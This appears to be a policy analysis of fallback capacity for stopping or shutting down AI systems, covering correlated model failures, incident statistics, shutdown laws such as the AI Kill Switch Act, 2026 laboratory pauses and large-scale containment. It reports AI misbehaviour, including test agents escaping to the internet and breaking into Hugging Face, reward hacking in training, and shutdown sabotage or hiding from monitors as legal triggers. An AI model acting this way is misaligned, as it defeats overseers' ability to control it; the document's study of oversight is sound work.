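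Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. If the gap holds up more widely, the usual pairwise measurements make a collection of models look like a better fallback than it is.

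None of these studies measures safety flaws directly. A model that gives a wrong answer about Colombian law has not deceived anyone or exceeded its authority, and models might share factual mistakes without sharing dangerous tendencies. However, the two problems likely have some causes in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that suppliers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and evaluate against the same tests, and that attacks designed for one model can work on another. It therefore treats different supplier names as weak evidence that models are independent, and recommends measuring the overlap again after each model update.

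A second model can still help reveal a fault. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two different programs and disconnected itself if their results differed by too much. The crew could then continue safely using backup procedures. The insurer could likewise send a sample of claims to two models and have a clerk examine the disagreements. But if the only options are to pay or refuse, two models that are both wrong about a claim will always agree, so the clerks should also check some claims on which the models agree.

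### Which flaws leave a usable substitute

Whether another system or an older version can stand in depends mainly on where the flaw came from. The table gives the most likely situation for each origin, using invented examples except for GPT-4o.

| Source of the flaw | Example | Older version | Another supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent update | GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Usually free of it | Usually free of it |
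| The model's original training | A supplier's own faulty training data | Probably has it | Probably free of it |
| The supplier | Criminals gain control of its servers | Equally exposed | Usually free of it |
| The customer's instructions | An unclear rule about income | Probably has it | Probably has it |
| Methods shared by all leading models | An attack that works on every one | Probably has it | Probably has it |

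If the flaw is in one version, another system or an older version is often a better fallback than people, because it can take over the full workload within hours or days. If all leading models share the weakness, access to three of them protects against outages but not against the flaw. The organisation then needs people, a rules engine or other software that works differently, and every other customer of those models will need the same at the same time.

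An organisation often won't know at first which row applies to it. Suppose the insurer finds 40 valid claims that its model rejected. It can run the same 40 through the older version and a competitor's model. If the older version approves 38 of them, the latest update probably caused the fault. If the competitor's model rejects 35, the problem is probably shared.

This test can make a substitute look too good, because the insurer chose 40 claims that its current model got wrong. Another model could pay all 40 and refuse a different 40 that the current model handles correctly. Before it switches, the insurer should also test the substitute on its 300 previously settled claims.

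If it has no time for tests, it can at least allow for the chance that the substitute has the same flaw. On the insurer's earlier figures, a 20% chance raises the threshold for switching only from 2% to 2.5%, but a 90% chance raises it to 20%. A substitute with a modest chance of having the flaw is therefore still well worth using, but one that almost certainly has it would rarely justify a switch based on an early warning.

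## Whether those in charge stop a system when they can

Suppose the insurer has kept 25 clerks in practice and found a competitor's model that doesn't share the suspected flaw. Suspending its own model would now cause little disruption, but the managers may still leave it on. Perhaps nobody has shown them the claims the model wrongly refused. Perhaps only the supplier can switch it off, or the head of claims would lose her bonus if payments slowed down.

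A fallback makes stopping an AI system less disruptive, but it doesn't give those in charge evidence of a problem, the authority to act or a motive to do so. Its effect therefore depends on how often they leave a dangerous system running because stopping it would be too disruptive.

Operators sometimes fail to stop a system for reasons that have little to do with the cost of a shutdown. Perez describes a leak of methyl mercaptan, a poisonous chemical, that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the vent pipes. Spare capacity at another plant would not have helped, because the operators did not know there was a leak.

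### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version listed 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

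In 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 voluntarily, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

Perez also asked what had prevented a stop in the other 972 incidents. In 340, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use it. A stop was also possible in the remaining 632, but in 506 of them nobody had the authority to require the use of existing technology, and in 126 the technology would have had to be built. The results differed greatly by type of harm.

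| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share in which authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving the most autonomous systems, mainly driverless cars, robots and software agents. Giving a regulator more power would do little to protect someone from a robot that cannot detect them.

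The 80% figure doesn't measure how often people refuse to stop a system, because many of the harms were over before anyone could react. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The same year, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez doesn't count this as stopping the system because the harm was already done. People are also less likely to report a harm that someone quietly prevented.

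The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treats harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because he thinks the main thing missing is a duty to remove it. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez checked the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the two models, and found that counting those as technical gaps would lower the overall share from 80% to 68%. Counting all 331 as technical gaps would be an extreme assumption, but it would lower the share to 28%, which shows how much of the result concerns deepfakes.

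The coding is also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved their disagreements. He also reviewed 24 mostly difficult cases in which they had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

### What the incidents show about dependence

The study did not measure how many people relied on each system, how a stop would have affected them or whether they had a fallback. A hospital that kept using a faulty model because it had no spare radiologists would therefore look the same in the data as a company that kept one running because it was profitable. Either could be among the 340 incidents in which somebody had the means to stop a system but did not do so.

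Even when nobody had the authority to order a stop, the operator could often have switched the system off, though no law required it to. The two models disagreed in 273 of the 972 incidents about whether to call such a stop available or missing. In these cases the system kept running because the operator was unwilling to stop it, and the lack of authority explains only why nobody overruled the operator. A fallback might have made some operators more willing.

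Most of the recorded incidents involve deepfakes, defamation, misinformation or biased classification, and few essential services depend on the systems that produce deepfakes. If fear of losing essential services were the main obstacle to stopping a system, we would expect people to stop deepfake systems much more often than others. Perez found no significant difference in how often people stopped systems across types of harm, after adjusting for how autonomous the systems were. Dependence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures to stop a system, but it could still be the main obstacle in a hospital or a power company, where there are far fewer incidents to study.

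Some American courts have kept using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, even though they had a fallback. They have used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions. Critics documented racial disparities in its scores, and defendants challenged it. Judges could have gone back to sentencing without a score, but in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let them continue to use COMPAS with some cautions. Perez attributes its continued use to the lack of any institution designed to review or withdraw it.

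Two decisions about cars fit the dependence argument better. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Two months later, the federal safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, but the recall was a software update and every car stayed on the road. Cruise's passengers could take another taxi, while Tesla's customers needed their cars to get to work. The comparison only suggests that reliance mattered, because the regulators and the faults were different and Tesla could send out its remedy at once.

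Perez found that people stopped 32% of the most autonomous systems, compared with 18% of those with little autonomy. He can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that people didn't yet depend much on the autonomous systems, since many driverless cars and robots were still on trial. If so, stops could become rarer as people come to rely on these systems.

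### When other people bear the harm

An organisation may also keep a system running because other people bear most of the harm. On the earlier figures, an insurer with clerks should suspend its model, at a cost of £10 million, when there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause £500 million of harm.

But suppose the insurer would pay only a tenth of the harm, because most customers whose claims it wrongly refused would never complain. Its own expected loss from leaving the model on would then be 5% of £50 million, or £2.5 million, much less than the cost of suspension. A purely selfish insurer would wait until the flaw was more than 20% likely. Without the clerks, suspension would cost £50 million, and the insurer would not act even if the flaw were certain.

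The fallback therefore lowers the insurer's threshold, but not to 5%. The threshold would fall that far only if the insurer bore at least £200 million of the harm, through compensation, fines or lost customers. Otherwise somebody else needs the power to order the suspension.

Regulators may also have mixed motives. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and the European regulator followed on 12 March. The US regulator, which had certified the American-built aircraft, was the last of the main aviation authorities to ground it, on 13 March. The US regulator may have wanted stronger evidence, and the delay was only two days, but a shortage of other aircraft in the United States probably does not explain it.

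### Who must stop a system under existing law

Perez found binding stop requirements in seven instruments: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law. Only the AI Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the South Korean laws provide for stopping the AI system itself while it is running. The others are narrower. The Californian law, for example, requires a supplier to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

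The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties. Article 14(4)(e) requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build in a stop control. If a hospital uses a high-risk diagnostic model, its staff can use the control, but no public authority can use it or order the staff to use it.

Article 26(5) requires a hospital to suspend its use of a model that it has reason to think is risky, and to inform the supplier and the regulator. The hospital has to judge the risk using the supplier's instructions, without being able to inspect the model. It also has to manage without the model if it suspends it, so a hospital without enough radiologists has a strong reason to decide that the evidence does not yet amount to a risk. A working fallback makes it easier to judge the evidence honestly. Fallback capacity may therefore affect how well this law works, even though the article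 does not require any.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. A withdrawal or recall could take the model away from thousands of hospitals and businesses at once. If the supplier does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

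The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Shelby reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main ones to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The change has since become law.

South Korea gives public authorities a more direct power. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. A hospital might well argue that it has good cause if it has no other way to treat its patients. Perez doubts the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government, with no dedicated body to exercise it.

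### California's vetoed shutdown bill

California's SB 1047, an earlier proposal, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model and every modified version under their control. Developers would have had to say in advance when they would use this ability, taking into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

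Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its clause on infrastructure would have made developers consider how infrastructure depended on their models, but it could also have given them a reason to hesitate before shutting a model down. A developer that knew a power company relied on its model would have had to weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of continuing. A fallback at the power company could have made that choice easier, but the bill did not require the company to prepare one.

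### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested found a way to communicate with one another and reach the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had control over the agents but did not know what they were doing.

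Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. One supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

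The bill would require operators to keep the ability to stop their AI systems. It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. According to Anadolu Agency, the incidents that could lead to a federal order include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct would also qualify if it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.

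After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a response in proportion to the danger. The government might first tell the company to slow the model down, limit access or disable one capability, and only later to suspend it or shut it down. The company would carry out the order itself. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime, and ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

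A penalty of that size could change the insurer-style calculation in which a company saves money by leaving a dangerous system on. But the bill would not help much with an early warning because, as Perez points out, it applies only after an incident has happened, not when harm is imminent. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, since nobody had reported that the model had escaped control or caused serious damage.

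The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that, to be covered, an incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to other people. The break-in began inside a test, and one of the models involved had not been released. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restoring the system.

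The draft text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes a clause on moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, since other organisations may rely on the model. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The backup clause could be useful if it made suppliers keep an older model ready. If customers could switch to it on the day of the order, the Secretary would have less reason to delay. But the bill regulates the companies that operate the largest AI systems, not every hospital or bank that uses them, and those companies can't keep a hospital's radiologists in practice at reading scans without AI.

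Customers can obtain some authority by contract without waiting for Congress. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies already ask their AI suppliers for similar powers. Such a contract could let the insurer itself switch off the claims model, which it may need to do long before a flaw becomes a national emergency.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party had won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

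Neither majority can override a presidential veto without Republican votes. President Trump has objected to measures that could hinder the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The agreement that AI companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and Perez notes that it contains nothing about halting a system.

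### Whether any law requires a service without AI

Financial regulators mostly ask whether a service can continue without a system, whatever the reason for losing it. This matters for AI because about three-quarters of British financial firms surveyed in 2024 were already using it, as Shelby reports.

A British rule that took full effect in 2025 requires firms to keep important services within their impact tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. Firms must also list everything each service depends on, including AI.

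The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks of their technology, test whether they can withstand disruption, report serious incidents and oversee their suppliers. AI that supports a financial service falls within these rules. Firms must also have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical functions, so that they can leave a supplier without interrupting their business.

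Both systems also address the risk of many firms depending on one supplier. Under DORA, regulators oversee critical technology suppliers directly. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system, and regulators can then set rules for it. Shelby says commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. But this oversight mainly helps keep suppliers running, and a reliable supplier can still provide an unsafe model.

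Perez claims that no existing continuity law requires a service that can run without AI. He cites three American examples: a rule protecting health records, security standards for the electricity grid and a handbook for bank examiners. They cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery. His claim is harder to defend against British and European financial rules.

His claim is still correct about what those rules expressly require, but it understates what they could require in practice. Suppose a British bank decides that its customers can tolerate losing payments for at most one day. If it accepts that a safety problem could take every leading AI model out of use for three weeks, it needs a way to process payments without those models to comply with the rules, even though they never mention one.

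The result depends on which disruptions the bank considers plausible. If it plans only for the loss of one supplier, a contract with a second supplier or an exit strategy under DORA may be enough. Regulators could close this gap by telling firms to test for the suspension of a whole class of models. They could describe that scenario without a new law, but they would have to persuade firms to take it seriously.

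These rules also cover only financial services. The EU's AI Act, which covers AI more broadly, says suppliers may make high-risk systems robust through redundancy, such as backup plans. It does not require hospitals that use these systems to have another way of treating patients.

Dependence on a system can be a legal reason to keep using it. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum safeguards for high-impact AI in federal agencies. An agency was supposed to stop using a system that did not meet them. But its chief AI officer could waive a safeguard after deciding in writing that meeting it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

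Such an exception makes sense because stopping a system abruptly could deprive people of benefits or medical care. But it favours agencies that have let their fallbacks disappear, since an agency that dismissed its caseworkers would have a stronger case that suspension was unacceptable than one that kept them. The exception would be safer if an agency could use it only for a fixed period, while it rebuilt another way to provide the service.

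### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

Under their own policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised to hold back in certain circumstances. Anthropic would delay development and deployment as needed, OpenAI would halt further development, and Google DeepMind would withhold a model from release. Perez found that none of the three policies commits the company to stopping a model that is already running. Most of the pauses in 2026 did not stop running models either.

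Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had twice interrupted its work earlier that year. In February it rolled back some of the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. In April it froze production versions of the environments in which it trains models by trial and error. Both decisions affected training, so customers did not lose a service. Because Anthropic disclosed neither decision at the time, outsiders could not judge whether it had acted quickly enough or resumed too soon.

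The US government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because of cybersecurity concerns, and the company complied under protest. Press reports cited by Perez suggest the delay lasted about two weeks, from late June to 9 July. Customers could keep using earlier models in the meantime.

In August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools. Development continued through work that met the controls. By late September, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra.

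OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic paused releases later in the year. These decisions also took nothing away from existing customers.

These pauses show that companies sometimes act before they have proof. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger, though it had not confirmed one. This fits the decision rule, since the interruption cost little while OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. Those models were a fallback in the limited sense that they kept bringing in revenue.

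But other motives could explain the same decisions. A company may pause to avoid a scandal, satisfy the government or protect itself from lawsuits. It may have needed the time to fix the model anyway. The pauses do not show which of these mattered most, or what the companies would have done if pausing would have cut existing customers off from an essential service.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June is more informative because it took a model away from people who were using it. Anthropic withdrew the model only under a government order that it disputed, whereas it had stopped training in February and April without being told to. This is consistent with companies being more reluctant to stop a system when their customers are affected, but Anthropic may instead have believed that the problems in training were more serious.

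OpenAI, by contrast, chose to withdraw a flawed update to GPT-4o from its users, but it had the previous version ready to replace it.

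## Whether fallback capacity helps in the largest emergencies

Fallback capacity may not be enough in the largest emergencies. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update because the previous version did the same job. A government that had to cut the electricity to stop an AI system could not switch back to an earlier grid, so it would need a different kind of fallback.

Gruetzemacher lists five things that an AI system outside human control would need in order to keep operating worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. He orders them roughly by how much shutting them down would harm people. His three classes of containment measures, numbered 0 to 2, broadly follow this order.

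### What people lose at each class

In Class 0, an operator might isolate a system, limit how fast it makes decisions or require a person to approve each step. Customers lose only one model, or whatever runs in one building, so a competitor's model, an older version or trained staff can take over.

Under Class 1 restrictions, a second supplier may be useless because its models may run in the same cloud region. Trained staff may be unable to help too. The insurer's 25 clerks can settle urgent claims by hand only if they can read the claims and pay the customers without the network, which would require local copies of the records and an arrangement with a bank that can pay people offline.

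Shops and hospitals would also need a way to get deliveries. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains. Suppose a depot normally sends out 200 lorries a day and could send 80 using telephones and printed lists. That might be enough if the depot had decided beforehand to carry only food, medicine and fuel in an emergency.

Once Class 2 measures cut the power, people need stored food, clean water and medicine, and some way to distribute them.

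| Class | What authorities stop | Fallback that people need | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One system, or up to one data centre | Another model, an older version or trained staff | The substitute has the same flaw |
| 1 | Computing clusters, cloud regions, networks and robots | Records, payments and deliveries that work offline | The fallback turns out to need the network |
| 2 | Power and production | Food, water, medicine and fuel | Stocks run out before the power returns |

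Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that spreads beyond one data centre probably involves many systems or many copies of one system, so authorities would probably have to close more than two or three buildings. If he is right, handling small shutdowns well gives an organisation little practice for the next size up.

He ties the threshold for each class of measure to the damage that measure would cause, so preparation lowers the thresholds but leaves a wide gap between them. Suppose restricting networks would cost a country £50 billion and cutting the power would cost £2,000 billion. If preparation halved both costs, a threat of £25 billion in damage would justify restricting networks, but cutting the power would require a threat of £1,000 billion.

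Gruetzemacher also wants an automatic circuit-breaker to disconnect the AI system if the breaker itself fails. This is a sensible rule for stopping a dangerous system, but a fault in the breaker would then interrupt the service even when nothing was wrong with the AI, so people would need their fallback more often.

### Food after a loss of power

Modern farms rely on fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, which industry cannot keep supplying without electricity. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) used a statistical model to estimate how much maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields would fall after large-scale damage to the grid. An earlier version, Mörsdorf's *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (2021), predicted a fall of 10–30% in the first year and 34–43% once farms had used up their fertiliser and fuel. Industrialised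 regions would lose the most and Africa less. *Catastrophic Risks to Food*, by ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after disasters, says a total collapse of industry could cut staple food production by up to 48%.

These estimates describe damage that takes a long time to repair. If a government cut the power for two weeks in winter, it might hardly affect the next harvest, but a cut of the same length at harvest time could ruin much of the crop. In a short shutdown, the more urgent problem is getting existing food to people before it spoils. ALLFED notes that losing the grid would also disrupt shipping and distribution.

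According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), the amount of stored food per person varies greatly between countries. The analysis assumes that infrastructure is undamaged, so people can still move the food. That assumption would not hold in a Class 2 shutdown, and a full grain store would be little help to a city 300 miles away.

A simple calculation shows why deliveries matter as much as stocks. Suppose a country has stored enough food for R days of normal eating, and its farms and shops can still provide a share s of what people normally eat. The store then lasts

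R / (1 − s) days

A stockpile that would last 30 days with no other supply lasts 60 days if half the normal supply continues, the same as doubling the stockpile. If people also cut their consumption to three-quarters of normal, the stockpile only has to provide a quarter of a normal diet, and it lasts 120 days.

Other supplies may run out much sooner. Suppose a region has food for 30 days and insulin for 20, but its hospitals have generator fuel for only four. The hospitals need more fuel by the fourth day, and the depot that supplies it may need electricity to run its pumps. Unless someone solves that problem, the region can withstand a shutdown of only four days, however much food it has. Gruetzemacher says the public cannot tell whether existing US plans would work if the whole country lost its critical infrastructure.

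### Whether the largest stops would work

Even if fallback capacity lets people survive a shutdown, they gain nothing if the shutdown fails to stop the AI system. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a system that had spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. He concluded that none is likely to be reliable.

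The pulses could wreck the power infrastructure that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. One government probably could not shut down the internet completely, because it has so many redundant connections, controlled by many organisations and countries. The AI tools might do less damage, but they are speculative and could escape control themselves.

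Even a partial internet shutdown would do great harm, because finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial equipment depend on the internet. Vermeer also points out that the shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to remove the system, and coordinate that work without the internet. One of the first fallbacks a government needs may therefore be a way for its emergency staff to talk to each other.

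Vermeer would consider the pulses only if they hurt the AI system's ability to threaten people more than they hurt people's ability to respond. A country with radios, generators and printed plans can keep responding, but this fallback capacity doesn't make the pulses more effective against the AI system.

The decision rule can include the chance that a stop works. If that chance is q, and a failed stop prevents no harm, suspension is worthwhile when

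p > C / (q × H)

Suppose the threat would cause harm of 10,000 and the shutdown itself would cause harm of 400. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is worthwhile once the threat is more than 4% likely to be real. If the shutdown has only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold rises to 40%. Preparation that reduces the shutdown's harm to 100 lowers the threshold to 10%. Fallback capacity is still valuable, but so is anything that makes the shutdown more likely to work, which a government could easily neglect while stockpiling supplies.

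Vermeer's pessimism applies only to the measures he examined. He left out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thought would probably be better if authorities could identify specific targets. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, similarly think it is technically fairly straightforward to shut down a dangerous system that runs only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. This makes an early stop especially valuable. Having a fallback makes it easier for a company to act on weak evidence, which may prevent an incident from reaching Class 1.

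### Short stops and open-ended ones

An accident may need only a short stop. Suppose the AI agents of several trading firms react to each other so quickly that prices collapse. Disconnecting the agents breaks this feedback loop, much as a trading halt does on a stock exchange. Engineers can then find the cause and restart the agents in what Gruetzemacher calls a "safe mode", which limits their functions until the engineers finish checking them. Reserves that last a few days might well be enough.

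If a system resists human control, Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until responders verify that the threat is gone, and nobody can guarantee when that will be.

Suppose responders have a 20% chance each week of removing the threat. The chance that the threat remains after four weeks is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. It falls to 17% after eight weeks and 7% after twelve. Doubling a four-week reserve would therefore cut the risk of running out by more than half, but no reserve would eliminate it. The real risk could be higher, because responders would presumably try the most promising methods first, and their weekly chance of success would fall if those failed.

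When the reserves run out, a government has to choose between letting people go without essentials and lifting the restrictions while the threat remains.

A government may be able to avoid this choice by restoring services in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests containment might hold if power came back while networks, including people's own devices, stayed disconnected. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

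The best argument for fallback capacity at the highest class is probably that it allows staged restoration, in which power returns before networks do. Many water pumps, refrigerators and hospital machines can run without the internet, but few can run for long without electricity. A country that had practised living without networks could restore power sooner and keep the remaining restrictions for months. The offline records and payments it needs for Class 1 would also shorten the time without power, which is the worst part of Class 2.

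### What has to be ready beforehand

Governments would also need to find the system, decide who is in charge and have the legal power to act. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested a way to identify which of these abilities matter most. They collected scenarios of loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI and cyber threats involving AI. For each scenario, they judged whether a government could use a given capability in time and whether anything else could replace it.

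In the vast majority of cases, the researchers thought the government could not use a capability it needed in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. Existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios but were much less able to handle loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of the 12, so the whole response could fail if one was missing.

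This makes partial preparation less useful than it sounds. If each of 12 necessary capabilities has a 90% chance of working, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

If the chance is 99% for each, the combined chance is 89%. Food reserves would help people endure a failed response, but they could not supply what the response lacked.

The ratings are only a demonstration of the method. Mengesha and colleagues identified 65 capabilities but rated just 13, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves and say they do not hold the results strongly. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might have, but such coordination seems rarely to be enough. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that could decisively end a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified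 in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

They also describe a failure in Britain's pandemic planning. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A country that prepares for one kind of AI emergency could likewise be unprepared for a different one. General reserves such as food and fuel are less likely to be unsuited to the emergency that occurs.

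Even a country with ample fallback capacity could spend the first few days of an emergency arguing about whether it has begun. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that developers set out who must act at each stage and hold regular exercises, and that governments coordinate across borders.

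### Stopping dangerous systems and sparing the rest

A government needs less fallback capacity if it can tell dangerous uses of AI from safe ones. Barnett and colleagues note that authorities might shut off AI chips completely or permit some verified workloads. A hospital may keep its diagnostic model if inspectors can check what a data centre is running. Otherwise, it may lose the model in a complete shutdown, much as Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

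Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for 35 measures that could help to halt dangerous AI activities. Fifteen measures, including inspecting data centres and shutting down chip factories, face no technological hurdles. Twelve need significant work. The other eight, including building controls into chips and monitoring AI use on ordinary computers, lack even working prototypes. A high rating doesn't mean that any government has adopted the measure, and the ratings are preliminary. But most of the plans for a halt that they examined rely on some technology from the last group, so Barnett and colleagues argue that governments must develop it before they need it.

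Some halts would require almost no fallback capacity. One proposed plan would stop production of new AI chips, which a few dozen advanced factories make. Hospitals and banks would keep the chips they already had. Halting production would be far less disruptive than a Class 1 shutdown, but it would not stop a dangerous system that was already running.

### When the system runs in another country

Thierer's objection that American law does not govern foreign systems is most serious when a system can attack computers anywhere in the world. If only one country suspends such a system, it bears the losses from suspension, stays exposed to the danger and may fall behind its rivals.

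Supporters of fallback capacity can reply that prepared countries could more easily agree to stop together. Suppose a dangerous system runs in two rival countries and will cost each of them £100 billion unless both suspend it. If only one suspends it, that country also loses £20 billion to the other. Suspending the system costs an unprepared country £120 billion and a prepared one £40 billion. The table shows one country's total loss, in billions of pounds.

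| The country's choice | Rival keeps the system running | Rival suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system running | 100 | 80 |
| Suspend it, unprepared | 240 | 120 |
| Suspend it, prepared | 160 | 40 |

An unprepared country does better to keep the system running, whatever its rival does. A prepared country still should not suspend the system alone, because it would lose 160 instead of 100. But if it expects its rival to suspend, it should too, because it would lose 40 instead of 80. Preparation can therefore make an agreement to suspend worth keeping, though each country still has to trust the other or be able to check that it has complied.

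It may be hard to check where an AI system came from during a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because this would shape the international response. A government that doesn't know where a system came from may not know which country to ask for help, or may suspect an attack.

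Countries can agree on some of this in advance. The British think tank Chatham House suggests that international bodies could use their own crisis protocols without waiting for governments to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. More than one major power also seems to take the danger seriously. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This does not show that China has reserves for a long shutdown.

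An agreement would also be easier to tolerate if it let countries keep more of the AI they use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI but keep today's safe applications, much as Barnett's cap on training would. This works only if countries agree before the dangerous system is in use.

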